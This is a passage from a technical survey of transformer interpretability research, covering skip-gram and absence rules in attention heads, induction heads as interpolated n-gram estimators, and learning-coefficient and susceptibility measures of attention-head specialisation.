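About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though adding more pairs improved the fit. Ranking pairs by gradients reached higher recall with fewer pairs than ranking them by weights, but precision was lower. F1 was generally lower in higher layers, where features also needed more pairs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder features may be partly responsible, since they were not trained to make attention rules short.

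The test is fairly lenient. Half of the examples are positive, so a rule that always predicts activation would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The negative examples are also easy to rule out, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature.

Precision in ordinary text could be much lower. Suppose that a feature is active at 1% of positions, and that its rules match 90% of these but also 5% of the others. Their precision would be 95% in a balanced sample but only 15% in ordinary text, which has far more inactive positions for the rules to match by mistake. The test also reduces activations to on or off, so it can't show whether the rules predict their strength.

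### Absence rules

Some features activate on a pattern unless another token is also present. One first-layer feature in GPT-2 small activates at the end of web addresses, following the rule "://" … "com". It activates on "http://video.cnbc.com" but not on "http://twitter.com". From "com", "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119, while "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097 and a value score of −0.007.

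Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and "twitter" a distractor. Its value score is only slightly negative, so "twitter" must suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Critics of skip-trigram lists described this same competition, and here it occurs in a trained language model. Someone who read only the passages that activate the feature would probably conclude that it detects web addresses and miss the exception.

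To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the key k with the highest value score for each output feature, then the query q with the highest attention score for k. They counted a feature as having a distractor if some other key had a higher attention score from q and a negative value score. The paper gives several figures for how common distractors are, which measure different things.

| figure | what it counts |
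|---|---|
| over a quarter | features in the first layer with an absence rule |
| over a third | skip-gram features with at least one distractor, apparently also in the first layer |
| a majority | skip-gram features with a distractor, with no layer specified |
| 5–25% | passages with the skip-gram pattern that also contain the distractor |

The paper doesn't define which features count as skip-gram features. If about three quarters of the first-layer features are skip-gram features, the first two figures agree. The third may be higher because distractors become more common in later layers. The last figure counts passages, and it is low because a feature can have a distractor that rarely appears in the same text.

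The search could also find many distractors by chance. Suppose that all attention scores were independent random numbers and that half of the value scores were negative. The score to beat would be the highest of 24,576, about half as many keys would be candidates, and at least one of them would beat it for about a third of the features. Real scores aren't independent, and the appendix chooses k and q by the product of their scores, which would change the chance rate. Still, "over a third" is weak evidence without knowing what the same search would find in shuffled scores. The search is also too narrow, because it checks only one pair per feature.

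An intervention provides better evidence. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues found the token that activates each distractor most strongly, then inserted one to four copies of it at the start of passages containing the skip-gram pattern. The average activation of the output feature fell as they added more copies. However, any extra token takes some attention and shifts the positions of the others. The same test with neutral words would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor, but they don't report one.

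### Counting rules

The rules so far depend only on whether a token is present, but a head can also respond to how often it appears. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a feature whose activation tends to be higher when the word "games" appears several times.

Softmax can produce this behaviour if the head has somewhere else to direct its attention, such as a marker at the beginning of the text. Suppose that n copies of a word each have the score s, the marker has the score b, and the head ignores everything else. The total attention to the word is then

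n / (n + e^(b−s))

If e^(b−s) is 9, one copy receives 10% of the attention, two copies together receive 18% and four receive 31%, so the output grows with the count. If e^(b−s) is 0.01, a single copy already receives 99%, so further copies make almost no difference. The same kind of head can therefore detect either presence or frequency, depending on how it scores the token relative to the marker.

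A counting rule can also compare two frequencies. If one token activates a feature and another suppresses it, a head that attends to both about equally will activate or suppress the feature depending on which token is more common. In theory, a head could use this to check whether a text has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of counting rules from GPT-2 small and don't estimate how common they are.

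### How these rules differ from n-gram rules

Skip-gram rules are similar to Nguyen's, since both keep some tokens of the context and ignore others. In his notation, +∗∗+ would match "If" and "then" with any two tokens between them. A skip-gram rule allows a gap of any length, so within a seven-token context "If … then" corresponds to six of his rules, from ++ to +∗∗∗∗∗+. Elhage and colleagues also found a few heads that attend mainly by position, for example to the previous token. If a head always attended to the previous token, its OV table would correspond to +∗, which keeps the second-last token and marginalizes the last.

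Nguyen's rules can't express absence or counting. A ∗ accepts every token, so it can't accept all web addresses except those with "twitter", and none of his symbols counts repetitions. An attention rule can also use any feature the autoencoder finds, such as one for Canadian cities, so it can cover word categories that his literal rules miss.

Friedman and colleagues take their rules from the weights, with or without a small sample of text, and then test them on other passages. The rules' predictions can therefore turn out wrong, unlike those of Nguyen's optimal rules. But each rule predicts only whether one feature in one head's output is active, whereas Nguyen's rules give a probability for every possible next token. The output features have no formal description, so the rules don't yet predict a next token. Friedman and colleagues also don't compare the rules with corpus counts.

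An ablation could begin to close this gap. If the "If … then" feature works as its rule describes, removing it should move the model's prediction towards what usually follows "then" alone.

### What the rules still leave out

Friedman and colleagues define each rule with one feature at each position, but attention scores add up the effects of many pairs of features. The pair "If" and "then" might have a positive score while their positions have a negative one because the words are far apart. Whether the head attends to "If" would then depend on the sum of these scores, which no single pair describes.

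They also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one that activates the output, but the two can differ. For example, a feature that activates after an adjective could rely on position to find the previous token and on meaning to recognize that it is an adjective. Friedman and colleagues suggest training autoencoders on the keys and queries, or learning the input and output features jointly, with a preference for short rules. A feature may also be spread over several heads, so rules for one head at a time would miss part of it.

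Later layers are harder to describe with these rules. In the first layer, a feature such as "If" corresponds to a token, but in later layers the input features need rules of their own. For a model with only attention layers, one could substitute the rules of one layer into the next to obtain longer patterns such as "a … b … c, so d", but the number of patterns would grow quickly. If an output feature needed 100 pairs, and each key and query feature in those pairs needed 100 rules, the full description would have a million combinations. The rules also leave out the computations in MLP blocks.

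Related work on QK attributions also breaks attention scores into pairs of features, but it traces them on individual prompts, whereas Friedman and colleagues look for rules that hold for all inputs. They leave open how the rules of different layers combine into larger computations. The best-known example of such a combination is the induction head, which in its simplest form depends on a head in an earlier layer.

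## Induction heads as estimators of n-gram statistics in the prompt

Researchers have connected n-gram statistics to a circuit most completely for induction heads. They know which heads count the n-grams, and they have a formula for how much each n-gram rule contributes to the prediction. However, the counts come from the prompt rather than the training data, and most of the evidence comes from very small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

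### The two-layer circuit

Suppose a prompt contains "Zilpha Crane" and later "Zilpha" again, where each name is one token. At the second "Zilpha", a head should attend to "Crane" because it followed the first "Zilpha". But the residual stream at "Crane" initially contains information only about "Crane", so a head in the first layer can't match it to "Zilpha". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the circuit needs two layers.

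A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token one place back and copies it into the current position's residual stream, so the stream at "Crane" also contains "Zilpha". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with these copies. It attends to "Crane", where the copy matches, and promotes "Crane" as the next token. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that in a 127-million-parameter model trained on English, removing both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

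### Counting exact matches

The current token may have appeared many times earlier in the prompt, followed by different tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) studies this case with Markov chains. In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last k tokens, so the chain is an n-gram model with n = k + 1 that generates text. The chains in the paper are mostly of order 1 and use only two or three different tokens. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn probabilities, which the transformer has to estimate from that sequence.

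The two-layer transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained developed an induction head that attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If the head attends equally to all of these tokens, their average is the in-context bigram distribution. For example, if "2" followed six of ten earlier occurrences, the head gives "2" a probability of 0.6. Edelman and colleagues also constructed weights that make this count exact in the limit of very large attention scores. The best possible predictor for their task adds 1 to every count, and the trained models came close to it.

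For longer contexts of k tokens, the induction head has to find earlier places where the same k tokens occurred. The obvious design uses k heads in the first layer, each copying from a different distance. Another design uses three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two layers with one head each, with an MLP block between them, are enough for any k.

The proof packs the whole context into a single vector. For k = 2, and with t_j for the token at position j, the first head stores

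v_j ∝ 3 t_{j−1} + 9 t_{j−2}

At the last position T, the query must represent the last two tokens in the same proportions, as t_T + 3 t_{T−1}. The MLP block produces this query by removing the oldest token from v_T and adding the current one. The second head then scores each position by the cosine similarity between that position's vector and the query, which is 1 only if both tokens match.

Partial matches get odd scores in this design. If all the other tokens are different, a position that shares only the older token has a similarity of 0.9, and one that shares only the more recent token has 0.1. This is harmless as long as the head attends only to exact matches. A small transformer trained on chains of order 3 learned first-layer attention that increased over the previous three tokens and then dropped to zero, as in the construction. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist.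 The paper's proof that training finds them covers only order 1, in a simplified model with most of the parts already in place.

### Giving partial matches some weight

Most long contexts occur rarely or never in a prompt, so exact counts over a prompt have the same weakness as exact counts over a corpus. The constructions above count exactly only because their attention scores are so large that softmax gives almost all the weight to the best matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what the circuit computes when the scores are moderate.

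Their version has k copying heads in the first layer, so the stream at position j contains t_j and the k tokens before it. The second-layer head compares those k tokens with the current context, one by one. For each r from 1 to k, the score of position j rises by β_r if the token r places before j is the same as the r-th most recent token of the prompt. Softmax makes the attention proportional to the exponential of the score:

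weight(j) = exp( Σ_r β_r · match_r(j) )

where match_r(j) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The head averages the tokens at all these positions, which gives

P(w) = Σ_{j: t_j = w} weight(j) / Σ_j weight(j)

A position without any match has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so it still counts a little.

For the prompt "a b c e b d b d a b", with k = 2 and both β's equal to ln 4, the weight is 16 for two matches, 4 for one and 1 for none. The current context is "a b", and eight positions have two tokens before them.

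| position | two tokens before it | token there | matches with "a b" | weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a b | c | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | b c | e | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | c e | b | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | e b | d | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | b d | b | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | d b | d | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | b d | a | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | d a | b | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 29. The head gives c a probability of 16/29, or 0.55, and d a probability of 8/29, or 0.28. The five positions without a match share the remaining 5/29. Exact counting would give c a probability of 1 from a single occurrence.

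### The same formula as a mixture of rules

D'Angelo and colleagues showed that this estimator is also a mixture of n-gram models. Write γ = e^β − 1, which is 3 in the example. A position with m matches then has the weight (1 + γ)^m, and for the full match this expands to

16 = 1 + 3 + 3 + 9

The position adds 1 to the plain token count, 3 to each of the two patterns that require only "a" or only "b", and 9 to the pattern that requires both. A position with one match adds 1 + 3, and a position with no match adds 1.

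Now let M be any subset of the context tokens. K_M is the number of positions where at least the tokens in M match, and K_M(w) is the number of those positions that contain w. Adding up the expanded weights gives

P(w) = Σ_M λ_M · K_M(w) / K_M

λ_M = γ^|M| K_M / Σ_S γ^|S| K_S

where |M| is the number of tokens in M and S runs over all the subsets. The fraction K_M(w)/K_M is the maximum likelihood estimate for a pattern that keeps the tokens in M and accepts anything in the other places. In Nguyen's notation, the tokens in M get a + and the others a ∗. The example contains four such rules.

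| rule | pattern | occurrences | share of the mixture | tokens that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | a b | 1 | 9/29 | c |
| +∗ | a [any token] | 1 | 3/29 | c |
| + | b | 3 | 9/29 | d twice, c once |
| unigram | [any token] | 8 | 8/29 | b three times, d twice, a, c and e once |

If "a b" had not occurred earlier in the prompt, its count would be zero and the rule ++ would drop out of the mixture. The circuit therefore backs off to shorter contexts without a separate component to check whether the longer one has occurred. As β grows, the patterns with the most matching tokens dominate the mixture and the prediction approaches a hard choice, as in backoff. With a moderate β, the mixture resembles Jelinek–Mercer interpolation, except that it includes patterns with gaps and gets its weights from the prompt's counts and β.

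These weights depend only on relative counts, so doubling every count would leave the prediction unchanged, even though a context seen twenty times is more reliable evidence than a context seen once. A larger β for longer prompts can compensate. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate best value for the case where every context has its own independent next-token distribution. For a vocabulary of five tokens and k = 2, their formula gives a full match a weight of about 59 in a prompt of 64 tokens and about 7,200 in a prompt of 1,024.

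### Pseudo-counts from the start token

Many models place a special token at the start of every text. In the construction, this token has the same attention weight e^κ whatever the current context is, and its vector is an equal mixture of all V tokens in the vocabulary. The estimator becomes

P(w) = ( e^κ/V + Σ_{j: t_j = w} weight(j) ) / ( e^κ + Σ_j weight(j) )

Each token gets the same pseudo-count, e^κ/V, as in add-constant smoothing. In the example, V is 5, so a start token with a weight of 5 adds 1 to every numerator. The probability of c falls from 16/29 to 17/34, and that of d falls slightly to 9/34. The pseudo-count doesn't grow with the prompt, so the real counts gradually outweigh it. When β is very large and κ grows with it, only exact matches and the start token have any influence, so the result is ordinary add-constant smoothing of the exact-match counts.

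### Experiments with trained transformers

D'Angelo and colleagues tested their theory on Markov chains of order 2 with five tokens. They compared three kinds of two-layer model. In the constructed model, they set every weight except the β's according to the theory. The disentangled transformer had the same simplified layout, but its weights were trainable. This layout had no MLP blocks and kept each head's output in its own part of the stream. The third model was a standard transformer with 64 dimensions, MLP blocks and normalization.

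In one task, each of the 25 possible contexts had its own independent next-token distribution. Add-constant smoothing is optimal for this task. Without a start token, the constructed model with a very large β behaved like exact counting and did badly on short sequences. Adjusting β to the sequence length brought it close to the optimum, and trained transformers learned a similar solution. With a start token, models could get close to the optimum while attending only to exact matches.

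In the other task, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar next-token distributions, so a partial match helped predict the next token. All three kinds of model performed about equally well, even though the constructed one had only two trainable parameters. They also clearly beat add-constant smoothing, but that is a weak baseline because it can't use shorter contexts. A well-tuned interpolated n-gram model would be a harder test.

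Attention patterns confirmed that the trained models had developed the predicted circuit. In the first layer, one head copied the previous token and another copied the token before that. In the second layer, the last position attended most strongly to full matches and less to partial matches. This also held on the second task with a start token. The weight matrix that compares contexts in the disentangled model also had the predicted structure.

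The researchers gave the models some help. They gave the start token its neutral vector and kept it fixed. When they trained the disentangled transformer without a start token, its first-layer heads already copied at the beginning of training. The evidence for the circuit consists of attention patterns and weights and includes no ablations.

On the second task, the learned β's were unequal, and a match on the most recent token increased attention more than a match on the older one. This makes sense because the researchers had built the task so that contexts with the same final token had related distributions. In the example, suppose a match on the recent token has weight 8 and a match on the older token has weight 2. The full match still has weight 16, but the two occurrences of d now also have a combined weight of 16, so c and d are equally likely. D'Angelo and colleagues offer an explanation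 for the unequal weights but do not prove that they are optimal.

### A law of rule selection

For the induction circuit, the weights λ_M specify how rules are selected, which Nguyen's account of optimal rules does not. Anyone who knows β can calculate these weights from the prompt alone. Every rule with at least one match contributes, so the circuit doesn't choose a single rule.

The mixture covers only some of Nguyen's rules: 128 of the 610 distinct rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. The head compares tokens at equal distances, so it can ignore a token but can't close the gap that the token leaves. No pattern therefore corresponds to a rule that drops a token.

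Nguyen's search for the closest rule can give a misleading picture of such a circuit. In the example, the model's prediction has a variational distance of 0.45 to the rule ++ and 0.39 to the rule +, which uses only "b", so the optimal rule is +. But the top token under + is d, while the model's is c, and the two rules have equal shares in the mixture. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the model did not use "a", even though "a" is why c is the model's top token.

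The theory also predicts the effect of an ablation. Removing the first-layer head that copies from two places back removes the information needed to match the older token. The full match then has a weight of 4 instead of 16, the same as each of the partial matches. The probability of c should drop from 0.55 to 4/17, or 0.24, and d should become the top token with 8/17. Checking these probabilities would be a stronger test than checking attention patterns, because the theory predicts the whole distribution.

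### The prior behind the estimate

The best way to turn counts into probabilities depends on the kind of sequences a model was trained on. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) separate this step from the counting by dividing in-context prediction into three parts. Selection finds the earlier positions relevant to the current one, accumulation counts what occurred there, and estimation turns the counts into probabilities. They propose that attention does the selection and accumulation, while the MLP blocks learn the estimation.

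Predicting coin flips shows why estimation needs its own step. Every earlier flip is equally relevant, so there is nothing to select, but the best forecast still depends on which biases the coin could have. Suppose three of four flips were heads. If every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the best forecast for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the bias can only be 0.2 or 0.8, the best forecast is 0.76, because 0.8 is now much more likely. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on each kind of coin. When both were tested on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the model trained on those coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other's over 256 flips, close to the theoretical advantage of 2.290 bits.

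In a harder task with 64 different tokens, each sequence had a hidden bias toward certain tokens, which affected what followed each token. When a token appears for the first time, it has no earlier successors to count, so the mixture formula would fall back on how often each token has occurred so far. In the setting with the most concentrated next-token distributions, that method lost 0.211 bits per prediction after 64 tokens relative to the best possible predictor, while an eight-layer transformer lost only 0.012 bits. The mixture formula therefore doesn't describe transformers in every setting, and they can learn better estimators when doing so improves their predictions on the training data.

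The division into three parts is a hypothesis, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge. Their experiments compare losses and don't identify circuits. The proposal also differs from the account of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which the attention head does the smoothing through β and κ. The disentangled transformers must work this way because they have no MLP blocks, but a standard transformer could use either method. Fixing the MLP's output at its average and checking whether the predictions remain smooth would help show which method it uses.

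### Why training pauses at shorter contexts

Transformers tend to learn to count shorter contexts before longer ones. Edelman and colleagues' models began with uniform predictions, moved on to the frequencies of single tokens in the prompt, and then switched quickly to bigram counts. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* proves that the gradient is close to zero at such intermediate solutions, and the circuit helps explain why.

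When a model that should count trigrams has learned only bigram counts, its predictions are right on average for each current token, and its remaining errors depend on the previous token. The gradient multiplies each error by the effect that a small change in the weights would have on the prediction. At this solution, that effect depends only on the current token and the sequence's underlying probabilities, so positive and negative errors cancel out in the gradient. The head that should copy the previous token also gets no useful signal, because it outputs nothing and the second layer doesn't use its output, and changing only one of these doesn't affect the prediction.

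The paper also trained its simplified two-layer transformer on 32-token trigram sequences with a vocabulary of five. At first, both first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. The loss then plateaued while both heads attended to the previous token and the model behaved like a bigram counter. The loss fell again when one head shifted its attention to the token two places back. In a similar run with 4-grams, the loss plateaued at the values that exact counting with shorter n-grams would give. Under further assumptions, solutions that match a context with gaps are also near-stationary, so training could pause at rules such as +∗ too.

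Edelman and colleagues provide evidence that the simpler solution slows learning. When they changed the training sequences so that single-token frequencies were no longer useful, models learned the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The theorem alone doesn't show how long a pause will last or that training must reach these solutions. It assumes that sequences and attention weights grow without limit, which leads to exact counting. The paper notes that it was unclear which estimator transformers learn from sequences of realistic length. D'Angelo and colleagues have since answered this for very small models.

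### Attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. In 107 heads, a one-token match with the current context increased attention at least threefold. In 101 of these, longer matches increased attention further, by a factor of at least 1.5. This fits the estimator of D'Angelo and colleagues, which also gives longer matches more attention.

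The form of the increase is less certain. When Oskin aligned the matches on the repeated token, attention across heads was 1.72 times the baseline for a match of one token, 3.80 times for two tokens and 6.08 times for three. If the β's were equal, each additional token would multiply attention by the same factor, but the factor fell from 2.2 for the second token to 1.6 for the third. Older tokens may matter less, as they did in the small models, but averaging over many different heads could also produce this pattern.

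Other results fit the theory less well. Oskin identified 13 heads in the middle and later layers whose copying was especially useful for predicting the next word. All 13 attended more to longer matches. But a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching context chose the same occurrence as these heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads correctly chose a different occurrence, which usually shared no preceding token with the current context. The heads must therefore use information other than literal matches.

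The artificial tasks couldn't have revealed this because their tokens are interchangeable labels, and swapping two labels throughout a sequence produces an equally likely sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that training on such data from a symmetric starting point leads to comparisons that depend only on whether two tokens are equal. English words aren't interchangeable in this way. When the current context is about a "cat", a head could reasonably match it to an earlier one about a "kitten".

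The start token also seems to have a different role in Mistral-7B. In the theory, attention to the start token adds an equal amount to the probability of every token. In Mistral-7B, about 60% of all attention goes to the start token and a few similar positions, and Oskin concludes that a head attends to them when it has nothing to contribute. The head adds its output to the logits, so when that output is near zero, the rest of the model determines the prediction.

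More generally, the head's output in the construction is already the next-token distribution, whereas in an ordinary transformer it is only one contribution to the logits. To reproduce the mixture exactly, a later part of the transformer would have to take the logarithm of the head's output. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* suggests that an MLP block could approximate this step.

### From the prompt to the training data

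Nguyen's rules use corpus statistics, which an induction head can't attend to, so the λ_M don't apply to them directly. A model that mixed stored n-gram statistics would need another way to set the weight of each one.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied a task that combines both kinds of statistic. All of its sequences use the same bigram table π, which a model can store in its weights. What differs from one sequence to the next is how much influence each of the last m tokens has:

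P(next token = w) = Σ_g λ_g · π(w | token g places back)

where g runs from 1 to m. The model has to infer the λ_g from the prompt.

They constructed a three-layer transformer that does this. For every earlier token in the prompt, the first layer uses the stored table to divide credit for it among the preceding tokens. For example, if π gives "barked" a probability of 0.4 after "dog" and 0.1 after "the", then "dog" gets 80% of the credit for "barked" and "the" gets 20%. The second layer averages this credit over the prompt for each distance g. Softmax in the third layer turns the averages into the weights λ_g, which the head uses to combine the table's predictions from the last m tokens. This amounts to one step of mirror descent, a standard method for optimizing probabilities, and D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that it approximates the best possible predictor. Transformers they trained from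 scratch developed similar attention patterns and learned a table close to the true one.

Here the model selects among stored statistics before producing any output. But each rule keeps only one token, whereas ". ∗ loved to" from Nguyen's study keeps three. The task also uses the same table at every distance, which would not work for English because the words right after "the" are very different from those two places later.

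## Tracing n-gram circuits through training and changes of data

Most researchers who study induction heads start from a known circuit and work out what it computes. One can also start from a pattern in text, such as a repeated name or a stock phrase, and measure which attention heads respond to it. Timaeus, an AI research group, developed two measures of this kind and tried both on one small transformer trained on ordinary text.

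### Sixteen heads and what they predict

The model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks, and about 3 million parameters. It trained for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions, code and other text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so "wavelength" is split into "wa", "vel" and "ength", and many of the n-grams it must learn are spellings of words. It learned bigrams in the first 900 steps and longer patterns after that. Its previous-token heads had formed by about step 9,000 and its induction heads by about step 17,500.

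Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, worked out what each head does at the end of training. They ablated each head, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked whether each token completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets, a skip n-gram or an ordinary n-gram. Eleven of the 16 heads mainly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences, usually of three or four tokens, that can have gaps. In the table, the number before the colon is the layer, counting from 0.

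| heads | type | patterns they help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | previous-token heads | repeated sequences, together with the induction heads |
| 0:5 | current-token head | unclear, perhaps some n-grams |
| 1:6, 1:7 | induction heads | repeated sequences |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | multigram heads | n-grams such as "Chamber of Commerce" |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | multigram heads | "years ago", "more … than", "prevent … from" |
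| 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | multigram heads for brackets | closing brackets and quotation marks, "neither … nor" |

Some of these labels fit better than others. Bracket patterns account for 98% of the tokens that depend most on 1:5, but only 23.4% of those that depend most on 0:7. The n-gram category is also loose, since a sequence qualified if it appeared twice among the affected tokens.

### How much a head has stored

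The local learning coefficient measures how precisely one has to set a model's weights to keep its loss low. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the trained model's. The coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂( V(t/2) / V(t) ) as t approaches 0

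which is the number of extra bits it takes to halve the remaining error. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight w and equals w². The settings with a loss below t form an interval of width 2√t, and halving t shrinks it by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval shrinks by only the fourth root of 2 and λ is 1/4. A weight that makes no difference to the loss adds nothing.

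Nobody can calculate these volumes for a transformer, so researchers sample nearby weights. They take small training steps from the trained weights w*, add random noise to each step, and pull the weights gently back towards w*. The estimated coefficient is proportional to the average loss of the samples minus the loss at w*. Wang and colleagues refined the coefficient in two ways. They could vary only the weights of one head, and they could measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code.

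In the second layer, the multigram heads that had memorized more patterns tended to have higher coefficients, while the induction and bracket heads, which follow a short procedure, had lower ones. The coefficient therefore gives a rough idea of how much a head has memorized without requiring a list of the patterns, although the evidence comes from only a few heads. Measuring the coefficient on different text helped to distinguish similar heads. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the Pile, but 1:6 had a much higher one on code. Ablating 1:6 most impaired predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, as expected if the head had specialized in code.

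The theory assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss, which is doubtful in the middle of training. The true values for transformers are also unknown, but Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly even if the numbers are inaccurate.

### The multigram circuit

A single head can store "prevent … from", because the prediction depends on only one earlier token. More complicated patterns may need a head in each layer, as induction does. To look for such cooperation, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns, and recalculated the coefficients using that model's predictions as the target instead of real text. While the previous-token heads were forming, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall and those of the second-layer heads rose. This suggests that the first layer was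 losing simple patterns it had learned earlier.

Ablations at different points in training support this. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped spell words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, the tokens that depended on it most included many closing brackets and none of these words. Early on, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", but head 1:0 later took over.

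The researchers then looked for a connection between the layers in the weights. A composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced, measures how much of what an earlier head writes can affect where a later head looks:

score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ )

Here W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head does not read from, the score is 0. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell at first, then rose together while the induction heads were forming. Meanwhile, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall. Wang and colleagues call the connected multigram heads the multigram circuit.

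Even two unrelated matrices have a score above 0, so the joint rise is more informative than the level. But the scores are computed from the weights alone, so they show only that one head could use another's output, not whether it does so on real text.

The researchers tested this for one head, bracket head 1:5. They fixed the first-layer multigram heads at their averages, recorded the bracket head's resulting output, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. The loss rose on sentences with nested brackets, and this effect appeared at about the time the first-layer heads were changing their role. On sentences with unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

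So the best evidence for the multigram circuit comes from the closing of nested brackets, which isn't really an n-gram pattern. Whether to close a bracket depends on how many are still open, and Nguyen's rules can't express that number. For ordinary n-grams, the evidence consists of the composition scores and the patterns that moved from one layer to the other.

### A covariance for every head and token

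The learning coefficient summarizes a whole head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure that also depends on the token, which they call a susceptibility. Write L(w) for the model's average loss with weights w, and ℓ_xy(w) for its loss on the token y after the context x. Now vary only the weights of one head, C, and let φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the resulting rise in the average loss. The susceptibility is

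χ = −Cov( φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) )

where the covariance runs over sampled weights near w*. Here is an example with four samples and invented losses. The context ends in "wa vel", and the next token could be "ength" for "wavelength" or "et" for "wavelet".

| sample | rise in average loss | change in loss on "ength" | change in loss on "et" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
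| 3 | 0.03 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The susceptibility is about −0.0024 for "ength" and +0.0014 for "et". Changes that make the head worse overall also make "ength" less likely, so the trained head probably helps predict it, which Baker and colleagues call expression. The same changes make "et" more likely, so the trained head probably makes it less likely, which they call suppression.

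The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material responds to a magnetic field. Here, a change in the training data plays the role of the field. If one mixes a small amount of new text into the data, χ is proportional to how quickly the average of φ_C over nearby weights begins to change. One can therefore use the covariance to predict the response to new data by sampling weights near a model that was not trained on those data.

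The link between the sign and the head's function is less certain. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effect of ablating the same head on the same tokens, for two heads and two kinds of text, and found almost no correlation. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the tokens whose logits a head directly raises or lowers. They take the lack of correlation as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. However, neither of these more direct measures confirms the labels "expression" and "suppression".

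### Separating the induction circuit from the multigram heads

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections and put the susceptibilities into a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They applied principal component analysis to each layer. This method finds the combination of heads that accounts for the most variation between rows, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

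| component | share in the first layer | share in the second layer | heads | tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | all heads alike | word endings and repeated pairs against word beginnings and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | induction circuit against all other heads | word endings against repeated pairs |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | the three bracket heads and two others | closing brackets, among others |

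The second component has the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head on one side and all the multigram heads on the other. Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair only if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in the Pile. Counts over the prompt would predict the second token of such a pair, but a corpus bigram would not. The component therefore roughly separates heads that use the prompt from heads that rely on stored patterns.

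Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated pairs and the multigram heads suppress them, but this holds only relative to the average response. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that the raw susceptibilities for repeated pairs are positive for every head, so the heads' responses differ in size but not in sign.

### Is 0.39% enough?

The second component has only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer, mainly because the first component is so large, so the small share alone doesn't show that it is noise. The first component leaves 0.86% of the variance for the other seven, and the second component accounts for 45% of that. In the first layer, the second component accounts for 39% of the remaining 4.66%. If the seven components were equal, each would account for 14% of the remainder.

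The estimation method may also inflate the first component. The covariance requires the average of ℓ_xy − L over the sampled weights. Baker and colleagues take this average from samples in which the whole model varies, but they take the other averages from samples in which only the head varies. This mismatch adds a term with the same pattern over tokens to every head's susceptibilities, and a component shared by all heads would absorb it. It is unknown how much of the 99% comes from this term.

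When Baker and colleagues drew the tokens ten more times, the components hardly changed, so they weren't an accident of which tokens were drawn. They could still reflect errors in the sampled weights, which would affect many tokens at once.

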